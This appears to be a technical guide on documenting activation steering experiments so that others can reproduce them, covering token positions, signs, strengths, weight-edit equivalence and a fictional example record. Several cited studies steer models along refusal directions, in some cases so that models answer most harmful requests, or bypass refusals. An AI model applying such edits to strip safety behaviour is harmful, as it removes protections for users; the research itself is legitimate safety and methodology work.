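3. Run the original behaviour and capability tests on four models: the edited and unedited versions, before and after training. Compare the gap between the two trained models with the gap between the two original ones.
4. If the gap has shrunk too much, compute a new direction from the trained model and test it at runtime before editing the weights again. If that fails too, go back to the unedited copy and apply the edit there.

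For a runtime edit:

1. Run the new model with the hook in place and the strength at zero to get a new baseline.
2. Measure the typical activation length at the steered layer and adjust the strength if it has changed.
3. Test the old vector, a newly computed one and a random one over the same range of strengths, and keep the old vector only if it works about as well as the new one.
4. Repeat the capability tests with a task that the hook can affect. In *Steering Under Compression*, accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU stayed flat at every strength when the hook edited only the last position, but fell from 80% to 36% when it edited all of them.

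## Reporting a steering experiment so that others can repeat it

To re-test an edit on a newer model, researchers need to know exactly what the original edit was. Many steering papers omit some of these details, and researchers who have tried to repeat published results have often got different ones.

### Evidence that steering results are hard to repeat

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three published methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The original studies had each used only a few models.

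Two of the methods edit activations so that a model performs a task, such as naming a country's capital, without worked examples in its prompt. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with examples, and the researcher adds it to the residual stream at one layer. A task vector is a residual stream activation taken from a prompt with examples, and it replaces the stream's activation at one layer. The table shows the share of model and task combinations, over 11 tasks, in which the edit recovered most of the accuracy the same model reached with five examples.

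| Method | At least half of the five-example accuracy | At least 90% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vector, after a search | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 35% |

These figures flatter the methods, because each takes the best score over all the layers tried.

The other method, DoLa, changes the final token scores rather than the activations, by contrasting the last layer's predictions with an earlier layer's. Its original paper reported that DoLa raised Llama 7B's score on one TruthfulQA measure from 0.41 to 0.64. Da Silva and colleagues found that the paper had summed scores over the tokens of each answer without first turning them into probabilities, which can favour longer or shorter answers. With the correct calculation, the score was 0.52, so the gain was about half what the paper had reported. DoLa hardly helped most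 of the nine other models, and on Qwen 2 72B the same measure fell from 0.63 to 0.46.

If a score of 0.64 becomes 0.52 on the same model and questions, the result has failed to reproduce, and a full account of the scoring would have shown why. Better documentation wouldn't help a method that works on Llama but not on Qwen, because that is a failure to generalise. The two failures are easy to confuse. With the function vectors, searching over strengths and numbers of heads raised the share in the last column from 20% to 52%, so someone who copied the default settings to a new model could easily have blamed the method when the real problem was a badly chosen strength.

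Software changes can also prevent a replication. Da Silva and colleagues left Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 out of their task-vector tests because Hugging Face's library had changed its caching and tokenisation between versions.

Results can also be unstable within a single model. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) cites *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) for the finding that difference-of-means vectors push behaviour the wrong way on 30 to 50% of inputs. Two samples of prompts can therefore give quite different averages.

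### What recent papers report

Guérand and Nguyen (2026), in *Topological Steering*, build a refusal direction from clusters of activations on harmful prompts. Their paper has a configuration table with 26 entries, including random seeds and the models that judged the answers, but still leaves three basic questions open.

- **Which positions?** The table gives the last prompt token. The method section describes an edit to the last token at every generation step. For a 50-token answer, that is 1 position or 50.
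- **Which weights?** The formula weights each cluster by a product of three measurements, and an appendix repeats this as the setting for the experiments. The table gives the weighting as "uniform".
- **Which sign?** The method adds a positive multiple of a vector that points towards refusal. Yet the share of answers that a safety classifier judged unsafe rose from 51.0% to 69.2%. Either the run used the opposite sign, or a push towards refusal made the answers less safe.

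The table also doesn't list the model revision, chat template, number format or decoding settings. Guérand and Nguyen chose their final settings partly by the judges' scores but name only one set of prompts for such tests. Some of the 18-point change may therefore come from picking the settings that did best on those prompts.

Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelized Activation Steering*, are more careful about their formula. They print one version to explain the method and say that all the experiments used another, which rescales each step to a set length. Their units of strength are harder to follow. In one comparison the strength multiplies the length of the difference between means, and in others it is an absolute length. One table lists 2.5 for plain addition and 300 for their own method under the same symbol, but the two steps are the same size if the 2.5 multiplies a raw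 difference of length 120.

The paper's default position for the edit is the last prompt token, but another of its tables has a "prompt only" setting. With the edit, the model answered 88% of harmful requests when this setting was on and 96% when it was off. It isn't clear how this setting relates to the default.

Abdullaev and colleagues and Azizi and colleagues both filled in the checklist of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and answered yes to the question of whether their paper discloses "all the information needed to reproduce the main experimental results". Another question lists data splits, hyperparameters and the type of optimiser as examples of what to include. No question mentions token positions, layer numbering, or the sign or units of an edit, so authors can answer yes in good faith and still leave them out.

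Published code would settle many of these questions, but authors often release it after the paper. Azizi and colleagues answered no to the checklist's question about open code but promised to release theirs on acceptance. *Curveball Steering* (2026) and *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) make similar promises.

Other papers show that a clear record can be short. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives layers 11 to 13 for one model and states that numbering starts at zero and ranges include both ends. It describes the edited positions as the prompt and the next three decoding steps, which for a 200-token prompt can only mean positions 1 to 203. It also gives the steering strength, random seed and batch size.

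*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) comes closest to providing a checklist for steering. It lists 14 settings under three stages (building the prompt pairs, computing the vector and applying it) and marks each as fixed or varied. It lists token position twice, once for where the activations came from and once for where the edit is applied, because the two are often confused. Model revisions and software versions don't belong to any of the three stages, so they need to be listed separately.

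#### Audits, formats and benchmarks

There seems to be no systematic audit of how steering papers report their methods. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) audits five papers on a related technique, in which researchers set one learned feature to zero and measure the effect. The papers whose methods it could confirm in detail either measured each feature at effectively one position per text or averaged in a way that hid the position. The omission is the same one, but five papers on another technique are weak evidence about steering in general.

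Shared formats are starting to appear. *AI Steerability 360* (2026) presents a toolkit that runs different steering methods through one interface and separates fixed settings from those that a benchmark varies. A configuration file from such a toolkit is a good record for anyone who uses the same version of the toolkit.

Benchmarks mostly standardise the tasks and leave each paper to describe the edit in its own way. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* criticises most authors for testing their methods on their own datasets. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) finds that shared benchmarks now exist but each covers only part of the problem. AxBench, for example, has 500 steering targets but checks for side effects only in fluency and instruction following. Ostermann and colleagues describe current practice as relying on custom code and manual tuning, and call for common evaluation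 standards and libraries of ready-made vectors.

### What to report

The items below are enough to rebuild either form of an edit. Most take one line.

| Report | Reason |
|---|---|
| The formula as run, its sign, and which behaviour the direction points towards | A reversed sign gives the opposite edit |
| The source prompts, the tokens that supplied the activations, and how you averaged them | Other tokens give another direction |
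| The exact model revision, and the chat template as text | Both change the activations, and the template determines which token comes last |
| The site and layer, with the module's name in the code and the number counting starts from | "Layer 14" can mean two neighbouring layers |
| The strength in unit vectors, and as a share of typical activation length | The same number can mean edits of very different size |
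| The first and last edited position, with a count for one example | "Generated tokens" can include or leave out the last prompt token |
| Whether the key-value cache was on, and whether requests shared cached prompts | An unedited cache can replace edited prompt tokens |
| The number format of the weights, the activations and the saved edit | Rounding can erase a small weight edit |
| Software versions, hardware and batch size | Updates change caching, tokenisation and rounding |
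| Decoding settings, the token limit, and the share of answers that reached it | A tight limit can reverse a ranking |
| Every setting tried, the data that decided between them, and the rule for choosing | The best of many tries looks better than it is |
| Results at strength zero and for a random edit | They show what the software and any disturbance would do alone |
| For a weight edit, every changed or added tensor and configuration entry | A missing matrix or an ignored bias makes a different model |

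The tokens used to compute a steering direction deserve more attention than they usually get. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compared directions from different tokens on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, using validation questions to choose the layers and strength separately for each. Directions from the last prompt token raised steering success on separate test questions by 0.20 to 0.29 over directions averaged across the answer. Combining prompt and answer text raised it by 0.25 to 0.41.

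*RACE* (2026) shows an even larger effect with a related method, which records activations to decide which neurons to switch off. When the activations came from all generated tokens, switching off the chosen neurons cut a Qwen model's score on a programming test from 82.3% to 3.2%. When they came from only the first generated token, the score was still 70.4%. Reporting only the number of neurons switched off would therefore not be enough for others to repeat the experiment.

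Reporting the number of edited token positions is safer than describing them in words. Xu and colleagues write that their vectors act "at every token position during generation", which could include or exclude the prompt. This ambiguity matters little in their speed test, which used vectors of zeros, but it would matter a lot in a test of behaviour.

A report should also describe the search for settings. For some of their tests, Abdullaev and colleagues list all 88 strengths they tried at each of two layers. They compared these 176 settings on 50 validation questions. The best setting's validation score will almost certainly be too high, and they rightly report its score on 50 other questions. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) likewise tunes on 30 invented examples that don't overlap with its benchmarks.

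Separate test questions remove the bias but not the sampling noise. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) uses 50 test questions per behaviour, following earlier work, and acknowledges that this limits the precision of each estimate. At a success rate of 50%, the 95% interval is about 14 percentage points either way, so a replication could differ from the published figure by 10 points by chance alone.

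### What to release

Five files cover most of what a written record can get wrong.

1. **The vector**, in 32-bit precision and before scaling to length one, so that others can recover both its direction and its original length.
2. **The difference between the checkpoints.** For most edits this is a small file with the names and new values of the changed tensors. New values are safer than subtracted ones, which someone might round again.
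3. **The code** that found the direction, applied the hook and edited the weights, with a list of exact package versions.
4. **The raw outputs** for every prompt, from the unedited model and the controls too.
5. **One test prompt**, as token numbers, with the next-token probabilities to expect before and after the edit.

Because the edited weights and the logs were public, other researchers could recover and check the formula behind GPT-6 Astra's edit to Qwen.

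Publishing raw outputs lets others score the answers again. Azizi and colleagues first counted refusals on Mistral-7B mainly by looking for set phrases, and found that the unedited model refused 12% of harmful requests. When GPT-4o-mini judged the same answers, the figure was 52%, because the unedited model often called a request illegal without using any of the phrases. Their improved vector still performed better, but a reader who compared the 12% with another paper's figure would have been misled.

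Sometimes there is a good reason to withhold outputs. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) withholds many of its texts because they come from a test that bypassed refusals. Its release states that readers can recompute every number in the paper from the released files but can regenerate only some of those files, and that they would have to rerun the models to get the original outputs. The release also pins the model revisions and includes a register of all 47 planned experiments, marking which were scored.

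The test prompt is the easiest item to report and perhaps the most useful. *RECLAIM* (2026) had AI agents try to reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers. In 62 of the 132 runs where the agents had to rebuild a method themselves, they either ran the wrong experiment or never checked the rebuilt method's result. *RECLAIM* also describes a better approach, which is to compare a rebuilt component with a number from the original paper before using compute on it. For steering, a few probabilities on the test prompt would be enough, and the check takes seconds.

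### A completed record

The record below describes a fictional addition that shortens answers. Example-8B is an imaginary Llama-style model with 32 layers and no bias terms, and the numbers are made up.

| Item | Runtime edit | Weight edit |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | h′ = h + αd, where d points from long answers to brief ones | New bias b = αd |
| Source of d | 200 questions, each with and without "Answer briefly." Difference of means at the last prompt token, length 3.0, then scaled to length one | Same vector |
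| Model and template | Example-8B-Instruct, revision 4f1c2ab. Template in `chat.txt`, no system prompt | Same |
| Site and layer | Output of `layers[13]`, counting from 0 | `layers[13].mlp.down_proj.bias` |
| Strength | α = +1.5 unit vectors, or 0.15 of the median activation length | Same |
| Positions | All, from the first token on. 249 for a 200-token prompt and 50-token answer | All, 249 in the same example |
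| Cache | Key-value cache on, prefix caching off | Same |
| Precision | Model in bfloat16, vector in 32-bit until the addition | Bias computed in 32-bit, saved in bfloat16 |
| Software | Transformers 5.3.0, PyTorch 2.10.0, one H100, batch size 1 | Same |
| Decoding | Most probable token each time, limit of 512 tokens, reached by 2 of 300 answers | Same, reached by 2 of 300 |
| Choice of settings | 6 layers × 5 strengths on 100 validation questions. Shortest answers that lost no more than 1 point of accuracy | Copied from the runtime edit, no new search |
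| Controls | α = 0, and a random direction of the same length | Bias of zeros, and the same random direction |
| Changed tensors | None | 96 new biases, 95 of them zero. `mlp_bias` set to true |
| Test prompt | Probability of the first answer token: 0.62 unedited, 0.48 edited. Tenth token of a fixed answer: 0.35 and 0.22 | 0.48 and 0.22, within 0.01 |

The 96 new tensors are the three MLP biases in each of the 32 layers, so readers will know that the 96 differences between the checkpoints are intended.

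Without the line on positions in the runtime column, two readers could follow every other instruction, with the same vector, layer and strength, and still write different hooks. One hook might edit every token, as the original did, and the other only the last position of each forward pass, which is also common practice.

| | All-token hook | Last-position hook |
|---|---|---|
| Edited positions | 249 | 50 |
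| Change at position 100, just after `layers[13]` | 1.5d | None |
| Cached prompt tokens that carry the edit in later layers | 200 | 1 |
| Same activations as the weight edit, apart from rounding | Yes | No |

The usable strengths for these two kinds of hook can differ more than tenfold, so the last-position hook might barely shorten the answers at a strength of 1.5. Someone using that hook could then wrongly report that the result doesn't reproduce, and someone comparing it with the published checkpoint could wrongly report that weight edits work better than runtime edits. The missing line alone would have caused both mistakes.

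Running the test prompt would probably reveal the mistake, because a hook that edits only the last position leaves 199 prompt tokens unedited and is unlikely to give the expected probability of 0.48.

### What authors can claim after testing one form

Authors who ran only a hook can report its effects at the stated positions and strength. If the edit is affine, covers every token and has an exact weight form at that site, they can add that a weight edit would give the same activations apart from rounding, because this follows from the algebra. They shouldn't report their scores as results for a checkpoint they never ran, since the saved file could have the vector in the wrong layer or load in software that ignores the bias. For the invented edit, a fair statement would be: "We tested this addition at runtime, at every token. Adding the same vector to the layer's output bias is mathematically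 equivalent, but we have not run that checkpoint."

If the hook skipped some tokens, or if its formula can't be written exactly as a change to the weights, the results don't support any claim about a weight edit. A weight edit would need its own search and tests.

Authors who ran only a weight edit can report the behaviour of that checkpoint. If the edit is an exact fold, they can also describe the matching hook by giving its blocks and strengths and stating that it must act on every token. Their results don't extend to hooks that skip the prompt tokens. Whether they edited weights or used a hook, authors should say so in the abstract, because "steering" can mean either, and they need to run both before claiming that one works better.
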